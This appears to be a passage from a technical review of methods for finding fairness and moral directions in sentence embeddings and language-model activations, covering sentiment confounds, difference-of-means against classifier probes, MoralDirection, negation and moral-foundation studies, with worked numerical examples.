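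ETHICS controls for wording much better than the list of 200 sentences, but it doesn't automatically control for pleasantness. In the dinner example, both reasonable grounds are happy events and both unreasonable ones are unhappy, so a pure pleasantness score could get all four right. The same score would misjudge someone who expects a refund because a phone arrived broken, since the reason is unpleasant but the claim is good. A builder using ETHICS should therefore test a sentiment direction on it and pick out the groups where that direction fails.

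A separate part of the dataset could be used to build such a direction. It has about 23,000 pairs of situations, ranked by how pleasant they would be for the person involved. Wording can mislead models trained on these rankings. RoBERTa-large gave "My cup is half full" a score of 0.2 and "My cup is half empty" a score of −1.7, although both describe the same cup.

Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, tested whether emotional wording affects judgements of what people deserve. They added phrases such as "Feeling joy" or "Feeling remorse" to 1,008 of the hard examples, using the same pair of emotions for all four claims in a group. They then asked seven language models to rate each claim from 1 to 7, and counted a reversal whenever the unreasonable claims in a group got a higher average rating than the reasonable ones.

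| Model | Reversals with a positive emotion | Reversals with a negative emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 20% |
| Qwen3 8B | 18% | 19% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 14% | 16% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7% | 7% |
| Qwen3 30B | 3% | 4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3% | 4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 4% | 3% |

The study had no version with neutral words added, so some reversals may be ordinary inconsistency. That could explain much of the 3 to 4% in the better models, but is less likely to explain 20%. An emotion's effect also did not always match its valence. On a separate set of everyday moral situations, remorse raised ratings although it is a negative emotion, perhaps because it suggests that the person admits doing wrong.

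Saim and Jiang also asked four people to rate 100 of these everyday situations. Average ratings rose slightly with both positive and negative emotions, and only one person showed the pattern typical of the models. Four people are too few to establish how humans respond, and they didn't rate the desert claims.

The same test would be easy to run on a fairness direction. Adding "Feeling joy" to the start of "The jury convicted the innocent man" should not make the sentence score as fair. Izzidien's word vectors failed a similar test with "happily", and current sentence encoders need the same check.

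### What a short sentence leaves out

In the list of 200, "The judge freed the prisoner" counts as fair. That is a reasonable guess, but the sentence doesn't say whether the prisoner was innocent, had served the full term or had bribed the judge. Freeing a murderer in return for a bribe would be unfair. Improving the direction couldn't recover the missing facts, so even the best possible score would only reflect what usually happens when judges free prisoners.

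The philosopher John Broome's 1990 paper "Fairness" helps to explain which facts are missing. *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents' Claims* (Sharadin, 2016) summarises Broome's theory as requiring that people's claims be satisfied in proportion to their strength. A claim is a duty owed to a particular person. If Ann and Ben both have a claim to the same £60 and Ann's is twice as strong, she should get £40 and he should get £20. The division described by "The manager gave Ann £40 and Ben £20" could therefore be fair or unfair, depending on claims that aren't stated in the sentence.

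When only one person can have the good, Broome recommends a weighted lottery. If Ann and Ben both need the same kidney and Ann's claim is twice as strong, Ann should have two chances in three. Ben will sometimes win, and "The hospital gave Ben the kidney" will then describe a fair outcome even though Ann had the stronger claim. In such cases, fairness depends on how the hospital made the decision, which a short description of the result usually leaves out.

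*To be fair claims have amounts and strengths* points out that Broome's original theory is also comparative, meaning that how fairly one person is treated depends on what others get. Several later philosophers have argued that fairness can also be non-comparative. The difference matters for a sentence like "The jury convicted the innocent." If a court convicted every innocent defendant, it would be treating their claims equally, so under a purely comparative theory none of them would be treated unfairly relative to the others. Most people would still call each conviction unfair. Volunteers who mark sentences without further instructions may be using either idea or both.

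ETHICS deals with some of these problems. Its desert claims include a reason, which helps the reader judge how strong the claim is. Hendrycks and colleagues also assume that the text contains every important fact, and they removed examples on which raters disagreed. This makes the labels more reliable, but ETHICS therefore can't show how a direction handles cases where facts are missing or people disagree. A builder could test the effect of missing facts by adding them to a sentence. For example, "The judge freed the prisoner after new evidence proved his innocence" should score well above "The judge freed the prisoner after his brother paid a bribe".

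Fairness also differs from moral goodness in general. *Treating Broome Fairly* discusses a doctor who can't satisfy every patient's claim to treatment. Treating nobody might be the only perfectly fair option, but the doctor should certainly treat someone, so an act can be right and still partly unfair. A direction that passed the four-way test might be measuring general moral approval, so it would also need to be tested on sentences in which fairness conflicts with kindness, such as "The teacher gave the grieving pupil a higher mark than she earned". *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) similarly distinguishes detecting that a text involves morality, which it considers a low bar, from telling fairness apart from care.

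It may be impossible to remove pleasantness from fairness completely. Philosophers call a concept "thick", a term Bernard Williams popularized in the 1980s, if it both describes and evaluates. "Cruel" is a standard example, because calling someone cruel describes how they act and condemns it. Calling an outcome "fair" seems to work the same way, since it suggests that people got what they had a claim to and expresses approval of that. Some philosophers think the description can be separated from the evaluation. Others argue that nobody could reliably identify cruel or fair acts without some grasp of why people condemn or approve of them.

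Subtracting whatever a fairness direction shares with a sentiment direction should leave the descriptive part of fairness if that part is separable from sentiment, but otherwise it will remove some of the fairness too. Kozlowski and colleagues found a loss of this kind when they applied a transformation that makes related directions more independent. The correlation between the models' word scores and human ratings fell by about 20% on average. A builder who subtracts sentiment should therefore test the direction on the same balanced set before and after. If the gap between fair and unfair sentences shrinks along with the gap between pleasant and unpleasant ones, the subtraction has removed some of the fairness as well.

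## Better ways to find a direction

A direction built from two anchor sentences depends on every quirk of two embeddings. Averaging over more pairs makes each quirk matter less. If fᵢ is the embedding of the i-th fair anchor and uᵢ that of its opposite, the average of n difference vectors is

d = (1/n) × [(f₁ − u₁) + (f₂ − u₂) + … + (fₙ − uₙ)]

*Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space with Human Judgments* (Erk and Apidianaki, 2024) describes contrasting anchor words as the most common way to build a direction for a concept. One published set of anchors for danger contrasts "safe", "harmless" and "calm" with "dangerous", "deadly" and "threatening".

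Averaging n difference vectors divides the length of the error by √n if each vector contains an unrelated error as long as the true fairness direction, as in the earlier comparison of two pairs. The cosine between the average and the true direction is then 1/√(1 + 1/n), which rises from 0.71 for one pair to 0.91 for five and 0.95 for ten. But if every fair anchor is also more pleasant than its opposite, adding pairs won't remove that difference in pleasantness from the average.

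A second option is to average examples of the concept instead of phrases that name it. The builder collects many sentences about fair acts and many about unfair ones, and subtracts one average embedding from the other:

d = μ_fair − μ_unfair

This method, the difference of means, uses the same arithmetic as before, because the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages. It works better because the sentences don't have to contain the word "fair", so the word's other senses cause no problems. The fair group can even include "The court convicted the burglar", which nobody would choose as an anchor.

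*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that subtracting matched examples cancels whatever the two members of each pair share. In unmatched lists, a feature cancels only if its average is the same in both groups. If 90% of the fair acts and 10% of the unfair ones are pleasant, the difference of means keeps 80% of the full contrast between pleasant and unpleasant. The list of 200 sentences by Izzidien and colleagues would have this problem. Using equal numbers of sentences for all four combinations of fairness and pleasantness would avoid it.

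### Why a trained classifier can disagree

A linear classifier learns its direction from labelled examples. Logistic regression, the usual choice, computes

probability that s is fair = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · s + b))

Here w is the direction and b sets the cut-off. Training adjusts both until the examples get high probabilities for their correct labels. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains that logistic regression can separate the two groups better than the difference of means when their centres are a poor guide, because it uses every example and not only the centres. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) includes another linear classifier, the support vector machine, which is trained to find the boundary with the widest gap on either side.

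In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) describe how the two methods give different directions when an irrelevant feature varies from sentence to sentence along a line that isn't perpendicular to the feature of interest.

Suppose an encoder returns two numbers for each sentence. Fairness adds (1, 0) to the embedding and unfairness adds (−1, 0). Pleasant wording adds (3, 3) and unpleasant wording adds (−3, −3), so pleasantness changes the embedding much more than fairness does, along a line 45 degrees away from the fairness direction. The four earlier sentences that cross fairness with pleasantness then have these scores.

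| Sentence | Embedding | Score on difference of means, (2, 0) | Score on classifier's direction, (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher gave the prize to the best singer (fair) | (4, 3) | +8 | +1 |
| The manager promoted his nephew over better candidates (unfair) | (2, 3) | +4 | −1 |
| The court convicted the burglar (fair) | (−2, −3) | −4 | +1 |
| The jury convicted the innocent man (unfair) | (−4, −3) | −8 | −1 |

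The fair sentences average (1, 0) and the unfair ones (−1, 0), so the difference of means is (2, 0). That is exactly the change that fairness makes to an embedding, yet it misclassifies the nephew and the burglar, and no cut-off classifies both correctly. The errors occur because pleasant wording also raises the first number, not because of the choice of examples, which is perfectly balanced. Logistic regression with little or no penalty on w would give (1, −1) or a direction very close to it. Because (1, −1) is perpendicular to the pleasantness direction, pleasantness doesn't affect the score.

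Both directions are correct, but for different purposes. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) distinguishes finding the boundary between two classes from finding the shift that would turn a member of one class into a member of the other. Adding (2, 0) to the sentence about the nephew moves it to (4, 3), the position of the fair and pleasant sentence. Adding (1, −1) moves it to (3, 2), which is on the fair side but also a sixth of the way from pleasant to unpleasant. The classifier's direction is therefore better for only scoring sentences, and the difference of means is better for changing a model's behaviour. In Marks and Tegmark's tests on true and false statements, the difference of means classified about as well as logistic regression and had more influence on the models' outputs.

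They also describe a correction that turns the difference of means into a better classifier. It uses the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each number varies within the groups and how far the numbers vary together:

d = Σ⁻¹ (μ_fair − μ_unfair)

Suppose each number in the example also has a little random variation, with a variance of 1. The variances are then 10 and 10 and the covariance is 9, which gives a direction proportional to (10, −9), nearly the same as the classifier's. The correction is harder to use with a real encoder. If the encoder outputs 512 numbers, Σ has 131,328 distinct entries, too many to estimate reliably from 200 sentences. The correction also assumes that new sentences vary in the same way as the ones used to estimate Σ.

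Logistic regression has a similar difficulty, because with so many numbers per sentence it can separate the examples by accident. Builders therefore add a penalty for making w long, which makes the classifier rely less on faint patterns. If the two groups are equally large, a very heavy penalty leaves w pointing along the difference of means, because every example then has equal influence on it. The strength of the penalty sets a compromise between the two methods, and builders can choose it by testing on sentences left out of training. No penalty helps when the examples are lopsided. For example, if every fair sentence in the training set is pleasant and every unfair one is unpleasant, the classifier has no basis for separating fairness from pleasantness.

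### Adding human ratings to the anchors

The labels "fair" and "unfair" don't record how fair a sentence is, but people can also rate sentences on a scale. Erk and Apidianaki tested whether such ratings improve a direction built from anchors. They used ratings of single words, such as how dangerous an animal is or how much wealth a piece of clothing suggests. Most sets had about 50 words.

Their simplest method looks for a direction d along which each word's position matches its rating. If xᵢ is the embedding of a word and yᵢ its rating, the method minimises

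Σ (xᵢ · d − c yᵢ − b)²

where c and b convert the scale of the ratings to the scale of the embedding space. Even the smallest embeddings in the study had 300 numbers per word, so 50 ratings leave a great deal of freedom. The method always fitted the ratings perfectly, and it did so even after the researchers had shuffled them among the words.

The method that worked best combines ratings with anchors. It minimises

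α × (error on the ratings) + (1 − α) × (1 − cos(d, d_anchors))

so d has to agree with the ratings while staying close to the direction from the anchor pairs. The researchers also added the anchor words to the rated words and gave them extreme ratings. They measured success by the share of word pairs that a direction put in the same order as people did, counting only pairs with at least one word that had played no part in the fitting. Guessing scores about 0.5.

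| Embeddings | Anchors only | Ratings only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| BERT | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| RoBERTa | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.69 |

The combination beat the anchors in all 50 tests used for this comparison. It gained an average of 27.3 percentage points in the fifth of the tests where the anchors had done worst, but only 1.7 in the fifth where they had done best. For the speed of sports, the anchors scored 0.46, no better than guessing, while the combination scored 0.78. For the formality and complexity of words, where the anchors already worked well, adding ratings helped little and sometimes lowered the score.

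Some errors resemble the problem with the extra senses of "fair". For example, the anchors greatly overestimated the size of a mammoth, perhaps because "mammoth" is also an adjective meaning "huge".

This is encouraging for fairness, because "it was fair" minus "it was unfair" is a weak direction of the kind that improved most. A few dozen rated sentences might repair it, although they would be nearly useless without the anchors. But nobody in this study rated whole sentences, and if raters tend to call pleasant acts fair, their average ratings would reflect that bias. The sentences should therefore include deserved punishments and pleasant injustices.

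### From the Moral Choice Machine to a moral direction

The first principal component is the line along which a set of embeddings varies most. It is the vector m of length 1 that maximises

Σ (m · (sᵢ − μ))²

where μ is the average of the embeddings sᵢ. This requires no labels, except that somebody has to decide which end of the line is the good one. In the four-sentence example, the first principal component is about (1, 0.95). It almost coincides with pleasantness, which varies most, and would sort the sentences by pleasantness alone. The method finds fairness only if the builder chooses examples that differ in fairness more than in anything else.

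The best-known use of this method for morality grew out of the Moral Choice Machine, which Jentzsch, Schramowski and colleagues introduced in a 2019 conference paper. They put an action into ten questions. Three begin "Should I", "Shall I" and "May I", and the others ask whether the action is okay, allowed, recommended, desired, polite, good behaviour or exemplary. Each question has a matching yes and no, such as "Yes, it is" and "No, it is not". If q is the embedding of the question and a and b are those of the two answers, the action's score is the average over the ten questions of

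cos(a, q) − cos(b, q)

Schramowski and colleagues tested the scores on verbs that a computer had sorted into "dos" and "don'ts". They took about 20,000 verbs from word vectors trained on Google News, measured how close each was to a list of positive words and a list of negative words, and kept the 50 most positive and the 50 most negative. The positive and negative words came from psychological tests of implicit attitudes, where they stand for pleasure or favour in general, so the "dos" include verbs about celebrating, travelling and physical closeness.

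Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2019) reported in *BERT has a Moral Compass* that scores correlated with these word associations at 0.73 for the Universal Sentence Encoder and 0.88 for Sentence-BERT. Both figures compare one set of embeddings with another, without any human judgments of the acts. They show that the questions recover how positive a verb is, but not whether the questions recover anything specifically moral.

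Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021), in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, replaced the answers with a direction they call MoralDirection. They chose 64 verbs, of which 24 are clearly positive (such as "smile", "thank" and "cuddle"), 24 are clearly negative (such as "murder", "slander" and "pollute") and most of the rest are in between ("travel", "talk", "apologize"). They put each verb into the ten questions, embedded the questions with Sentence-BERT, and averaged the ten embeddings. The first principal component of the 64 averages is the moral direction m. The score of a new phrase with embedding u is u · m divided by the largest score in the set, that of "kill people", which keeps scores between −1 and 1.

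With the principal component, the builder doesn't need to find an exact opposite for each verb, which is difficult for actions like "steal" or "help".

To compare the scores with human opinion, the researchers asked 117 yes-or-no questions such as "Should I kill time?". Some named only an action, but most added context. In Darmstadt, 29 students answered under controlled conditions. Another 234 people from ten countries answered online, not counting 48 whom the researchers excluded for failing control questions or giving nearly the same answer throughout. An action's human score was 1 if everybody answered yes and −1 if everybody answered no. MoralDirection's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.78 for the students and 0.79 for the online group.

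Individual scores show what a correlation of this size can hide.

| Action | MoralDirection | Students | Online group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing people | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| Killing time | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Helping | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Helping a thief | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| Helping old people | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Having savings | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Eating meat | −0.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Having a gun to defend myself | −0.7 | −0.7 | 0.0 |

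The method gives different scores to killing time and killing people, and to helping and helping a thief. Scoring the verb alone could not do this. But helping old people scores as almost neutral, and eating meat scores as badly as stealing.

The result depends heavily on the choice of verbs. When the researchers repeated the whole procedure with three random sets of 64 verbs from the 1,000 most common in English, the correlations with the students' answers were 0.64, 0.60 and −0.01. A different hand-picked set of "dos" and "don'ts", with no verbs in common with the first, gave scores that correlated at 0.92 with the original ones. So the method is reliable only if someone has already sorted good verbs from bad ones, which supplies much of the information that labels would, even though the calculation itself uses none.

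The choice of encoder also matters. In Sentence-BERT, the first component accounted for 25.6% of the variation among the verbs, which the paper incorrectly calls the majority. The next two components had almost no correlation with human scores (0.03 and −0.01), which is better evidence that the first one holds most of the moral information. In the Universal Sentence Encoder, the first component accounted for only 12.1% and the second for 7.9%, and the researchers found no single clear direction. Its scores followed human opinion less closely than Sentence-BERT's, especially for actions with context, and scores from averaged GloVe vectors correlated only weakly with human opinion. Izzidien and colleagues used the Universal Sentence Encoder to test "fair" minus "unfair", so some of that direction's errors may come from the encoder.

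The researchers did not fit the direction to the ratings, but nearly all the rated actions contain one of the 64 verbs used to define it, so the correlation of 0.78 is little evidence of how well the method handles other verbs. A harder test used 966 pairs of sentences from the part of the ETHICS dataset about everyday morality. One sentence in each pair describes something acceptable, and the other makes a small change that turns it into something wrong, such as shooting at a person instead of a paper target. MoralDirection gave the acceptable sentence the higher score in 84% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

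The researchers also used the direction to filter the output of GPT-2, an early text generator, by removing possible next words that would take the text's score below a cut-off. They started from prompts that tended to lead to toxic text and generated ten continuations of each. With the cut-off at zero, the chance that at least one of the ten was toxic fell from 71% to 31%.

None of these tests separates moral valence from pleasantness. Pleasantness guided the original choice of verbs, shooting a person is unpleasant as well as wrong, and toxic text is unpleasant by definition. "Should I" questions are also about what is acceptable or advisable in general. People may say yes to having savings because it is prudent, not because it is fair.

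### The same method in five languages

In *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models*, Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues (2022) machine-translated the verbs and questions and built moral directions in English, Arabic, Czech, German and Chinese. They used a multilingual model, XLM-R, and a separate model for each language. Averaging the models' token vectors mostly failed, so they trained the models further on sentence pairs labelled for entailment and contradiction, as in Sentence-BERT. The figures are correlations with the answers from the online study.

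| Model | English | Arabic | Czech | German | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R, averaged token vectors | −0.30 | −0.07 | −0.03 | −0.14 | 0.10 |
| XLM-R, after sentence training | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Separate models, averaged token vectors | −0.13 | 0.46 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Separate models, after sentence training | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

Every row uses the same verbs, questions and method of finding the direction, so almost all of the improvement comes from the sentence training. Finding a moral direction with this method seems to require an encoder that represents whole sentences well. The high correlations do not show that the directions capture each culture's own norms, because the original study had no participants recruited as Arabic or Czech speakers.

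The researchers next scored film and television subtitles in pairs of languages and read the 500 pairs whose scores differed most for each combination of models. This search was designed to find mistakes, so it shows what they look like but not how common they are. The English subtitle "Traitors like you!" scored +0.19 in the English model and +0.72 in XLM-R, probably because "like you" sounds friendly. The German version scored −0.56 and −0.39. XLM-R gave "Pures Gift", German for "pure poison", a score of +0.65, perhaps because of the English word "gift". It scored "Ich erwürg dich!" ("I'll strangle you!") at +0.90, for no obvious reason.

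Hämmerl and colleagues conclude that the method suits short, unambiguous phrases, like the ones that define the direction, but relies too heavily on single words. It does badly on negation and on some phrases whose meaning depends on how the words combine. It also scores every sentence, including morally neutral ones, and the score can be more or less random.

These weaknesses caused problems when the researchers tried the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which psychologists use to measure how much people value care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. They had to remove "not" and "never" from some statements. They also reworded statements that condemn a bad act, because the negative words lowered the score even when most people would agree with the statement. Even then, no model's pattern of scores matched the averages of people in any of the countries compared. A fairness score would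 have the same problem with a sentence such as "It is wrong to cheat your tenants".

### When one direction is not enough

Research on truth offers an explanation for the trouble with negation. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, studied the internal activations of language models as they processed simple statements, such as "The city of Bhopal is in India". Earlier researchers had trained classifiers to recognise true statements, only to find that they failed on sentences with "not". Bürger and colleagues traced the failure to a second direction. They model the activation for a statement on a given topic as

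a ≈ μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P

where μ is the average for the topic, τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector t_G is a general truth direction. The other vector, t_P, points from false to true for plain statements and from true to false for negated ones.

Among plain statements, true and false ones differ by 2(t_G + t_P), so a classifier that sees only plain statements learns roughly the direction t_G + t_P. Among negated statements, the difference is 2(t_G − t_P). Its dot product with the learned direction is

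2 (t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = 2 (‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²)

If the two vectors have the same length, this is zero, and the direction cannot tell true negated statements from false ones at all.

Adding "not" reverses the truth of a statement, so the product τp records whether the statement would be true without the "not". An analogous direction for fairness would reflect how fair the act mentioned in a sentence is, whether or not anyone did it. "The guard did not hit the prisoner" would then score as unfair because of "hit". Directions built only from sentences without negation, including the fair-minus-unfair direction and MoralDirection, may contain a large component of this kind. Nobody has yet measured this for fairness.

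Bürger and colleagues estimated both vectors from equal numbers of plain and negated statements on six topics, leaving out one topic at a time for testing. In the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, t_G separated true from false in both kinds of statement. The other vector, t_P, was accurate on plain statements and almost always wrong on negated ones. Statements joined by "and" or "or" added little beyond these two dimensions.

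They then built a lie detector from t_G and a direction that indicates whether a statement is negated, and compared it with ordinary logistic regression trained on the same statements.

| Test | Lie detector | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| New topics | 93.9% | 94.5% |
| Statements joined by "and" or "or" | 75.1% | 70.2% |
| Lies and honest replies in role-play | 95% | 79% |

On new topics, logistic regression did as well as the more elaborate detector. Adding negated statements to the training set was evidently enough, and someone building a fairness direction could do the same without a new method. The more elaborate detector did better on unfamiliar kinds of text, though the role-play test had only 104 replies, all from one model.

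A subspace of several dimensions gives each sentence more than one score. The builder finds k directions, computes s · d₁, …, s · dₖ, and either reports all the scores or trains a small classifier on them, as Izzidien and colleagues did with the five factors behind their five-factor vector. Extra dimensions can separate qualities that a single number would mix, but each one needs separate evidence that it measures what its name suggests.

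Park, Liscio and Murukannaiah (2024) argue in *Morality is Non-Binary* that one line from wrong to right is too crude, because people weigh several values against each other. In a debate about immigration, for example, someone may care about both equal opportunities and loyalty to their own group. The researchers used about 35,000 tweets that annotators had labelled with ten moral elements, in five opposed pairs such as fairness and cheating, or care and harm.

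They retrained a sentence encoder by contrastive learning, which moves embeddings with the same meaning together and others apart. If h is the embedding of a tweet and h⁺ that of a tweet with the same labels, the basic loss is

−log [ e^(cos(h, h⁺)/t) / Σⱼ e^(cos(h, hⱼ⁺)/t) ]

where the sum runs over all the partners in the batch and t controls how sharply the loss penalises near misses. The loss is small only if the tweet lies much closer to its own partner than to the others. The researchers also gave each tweet a contrasting one. For half of the training data, the contrast had the opposite label, such as cheating for fairness. For the other half, it came from a different pair, such as harm.

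To test the result on other material, they embedded words from a separately compiled dictionary of moral terms and sorted them automatically into ten clusters. The share of words that belonged to the most common element in their cluster was 56% for the original encoder, 45% after retraining without labels, and 71% after retraining with labels. In the original encoder, the words fell most naturally into just two groups, which were not very distinct. The researchers see this as the same split between "dos" and "don'ts" that MoralDirection uses. Human labels therefore seem necessary for separating fairness from other moral qualities, at least in this encoder.

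Even after this training, fairness is not independent of the other values. Park and colleagues report the average cosine between words of each pair of elements. For embeddings of length 1, an average cosine equals the dot product of two mean vectors, which is enough to compare the directions that a difference of means would give. With F, C, K and H for the mean vectors of fairness, cheating, care and harm, the dictionary words give

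(F − C) · (K − H) = 0.307 − 0.251 − 0.189 + 0.359 = 0.226

Dividing the dot product of the two differences by their lengths, about 0.63 and 0.73, gives a cosine of 0.49. The same calculation for the training tweets gives 0.47. "Fairness minus cheating" and "care minus harm" are therefore about 60 degrees apart, so they are different directions but share a good deal, which may be general approval. Subtracting the part that lies along "care minus harm" would leave 87% of the fairness direction's length. A builder could then check whether the remainder still separates fair acts from unfair ones when both are equally kind.

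The retrained encoder does not solve the problem of neutral sentences. Tweets labelled as non-moral were no more similar to one another (average cosine 0.31) than to tweets about betrayal (0.33), so they do not form a separate region where a score could mean "not a moral matter". Some of them may be moral, because the dataset also uses this label when annotators did not reach a majority. The annotators often disagreed, and all the tweets are in English and mostly about American controversies, so a fairness direction from this space would need new tests before being used on other kinds of text.

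## Fairness directions inside large language models

Most of the directions described so far come from encoders trained to represent whole sentences, but researchers have also looked for fairness in the much larger models behind chatbots. Fitz made an early attempt in 2023 by rebuilding the five-factor vector of Izzidien and colleagues with newer OpenAI embeddings of 1,536 numbers each. Fitz reports that fair and unfair sentences lie in two separate regions of the embedding space, and concludes that the model behind ChatGPT can represent moral dimensions of fairness. The evidence is a graph of dots and lines, and Fitz's drawing method accounts for much of its appearance.

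### A graph of GPT embeddings

The method comes from topology, the branch of mathematics that studies how shapes are connected. It turns a set of embeddings into a graph in five steps.

1. Score every sentence by projecting its embedding onto the five-factor direction.
2. Cut the range of scores into intervals that overlap a little.
3. Within each interval, sort the sentences into clusters using their full embeddings.
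4. Draw a dot for each cluster, and a line between two dots if their clusters have a sentence in common. This can happen because the intervals overlap.
5. Colour each dot according to its sentences' scores.

The method groups sentences by score before it compares their embeddings, so sentences with very different scores can never share a dot. High-scoring and low-scoring dots would have different colours whatever direction Fitz had used, even a random one.

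The choice of intervals partly determines whether the graph splits into two pieces. Suppose six sentences score −0.3, −0.2, −0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and the sentences in each interval form a single cluster. With intervals from −0.35 to 0.05 and from −0.05 to 0.35, no sentence falls in the overlap, so the graph has two unconnected dots. With the same embeddings but intervals from −0.35 to 0.15 and from −0.15 to 0.35, the two middle sentences fall in both intervals, so a line joins the dots. Fitz reports neither the intervals nor the clustering settings.

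Fitz argues that an untrained model would almost never produce such a separation, but doesn't test an untrained model or a random direction. The paper also contradicts itself. Its text describes two regions with no lines between them, but the caption of the same picture describes the regions as linked through one cluster of morally ambiguous sentences. Such sentences would be surprising in this collection, since the volunteers who checked the list of 200 agreed on every label.

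Another version of the graph is more informative because its colours show human judgements of the sentences instead of their scores. Those judgements were not used in the grouping, so a match between the two versions suggests that the five-factor vector still sorts these sentences in newer embeddings. However, Fitz gives no accuracy figure to compare with the 97% that the same vector reached with Sentence-BERT. The list also still has the problem that most of its fair acts are pleasant and most of its unfair ones are violent.

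Fitz describes the source of the embeddings only as a "GPT-3.5 based embedding model". It was almost certainly text-embedding-ada-002, OpenAI's model for this purpose in 2023, which returns 1,536 numbers per text. OpenAI did not let outside researchers read GPT-3.5's internal activations. The graph therefore describes sentence embeddings, and Fitz's remarks about patterns of neuronal activation inside ChatGPT go beyond the data. Studying activations directly requires models with published weights, which the 2026 studies use.

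### Text about fairness and fair acts

Several of these studies rely on Moral Foundations Theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and others developed. According to the theory, moral judgement draws on several partly separate concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, with liberty as a later addition. Each concern has an opposing vice, which for fairness is cheating. A recent revision splits fairness into equality, where everyone gets the same, and proportionality, where people get what they have earned. The two can conflict, for example over equal pay for unequal work, but the studies described here treat fairness as a single concern.

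In this research, a "fairness direction" can be a topic direction, which separates text about fairness from other text, or a fair-unfair direction, which separates fair acts from unfair ones. Izzidien and colleagues wanted the second kind.

| Sentence | Position on a topic direction | Position on a fair-unfair direction |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher marked every essay by the same rules | high | high |
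| The teacher sold good marks to the richest pupils | high | low |
| The teacher marked the essays on Tuesday | low | middle |

The choice of examples determines which direction a difference of means will find. Suppose a neutral sentence has the activation c, a sentence about a fair act has c + t + v, and one about an unfair act has c + t − v, where t is the topic of fairness and v is the fairness of the act. Subtracting the average for unfair acts from the average for fair acts gives 2v, so the topic cancels. Subtracting neutral sentences from sentences about fairness gives

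t + (2p − 1)v

where p is the share of those sentences that describe fair acts. If half of them do, the result is t alone, which cannot tell the honest teacher from the corrupt one. If all of them describe cheating, the result is t − v, which points partly towards unfairness.

### Fairness as a topic

In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Orion Reblitz-Richardson looked for topic directions in three small OLMo models from the research institute Ai2. For each of six moral foundations, he trained a probe to separate 32 moral sentences from 32 neutral ones matched in length, structure and subject. Fairness and cheating shared one label, so the fairness probe was not trained to distinguish them. In the smallest model, it classified at least 15 of 16 test sentences correctly at every layer. With so few sentences, even a perfect score is compatible with a true accuracy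 of 79%.

The main finding is that the six directions partly overlap. Their average cosine was 0.26 at the eighth of the smallest model's 16 layers, compared with 0.013 for six comparison directions that Reblitz-Richardson built in the same way for sentiment, register, grammaticality, tense, number and topic. By the same reasoning as for the vectors that "not" adds to a sentence, the part shared by the directions for fairness, care, loyalty and the rest accounts for about 26% of each one's squared length. Most of the fairness direction is therefore specific to fairness.

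That common part could be morality or, as Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges, emotion. Sentences about cheating, cruelty and betrayal are more emotional than their neutral partners. The comparison directions can't rule out emotion, because sentiment was the only emotional one and there was no second to compare it with. A better comparison would use several kinds of text that are emotional but not moral.

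The fairness direction also depended heavily on the sentences used to find it. Reblitz-Richardson built a second set of directions from 30 short scenes that psychologists had written and tested, five for each foundation. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the two fairness directions had a cosine of only 0.14. Directions for different foundations within the original dataset, found by the same method, had an average cosine of 0.41 at a nearby layer. The original fairness direction therefore seems to have been more similar to the directions for other foundations in its own dataset than to the fairness direction from the second dataset. Some of the disagreement arises because five scenes give a noisy direction. Reblitz-Richardson takes the positive cosine as a sign that both datasets capture something real.

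Another of the study's tests is relevant to Fitz's claim about separate regions. An algorithm grouped the moral sentences by their activations, without labels, and the groups hardly matched the foundations. The best agreement was 0.03, where 1 would be perfect. Probes still identified the foundations almost perfectly, so a direction can work well even when the sentences don't form separate regions.

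*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study, covering 14 models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. It uses 217 one-sentence scenes about fairness and 216 about breaches of social convention. GPT-5-mini wrote most of them from published examples, and experts checked them all. The fairness vector is the average last-token activation for the fairness scenes minus the average for the convention scenes. The published scenes show violations, such as a person mocking a stranger, so the fairness set contains cheating rather than fair dealing. By the formula above, the vector may lean towards unfairness, although subtracting breaches of convention should cancel some of the general disapproval. Yu and colleagues themselves describe these vectors as recording whether a moral foundation is present.

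They also checked the scenes for sentiment with VADER, the word-list tool that Izzidien and colleagues had used. The fairness scenes averaged +0.04 and the convention scenes +0.01, so the vector probably doesn't come from a simple difference in pleasant words. But VADER is a crude check, since it rated the conviction of the innocent as positive.

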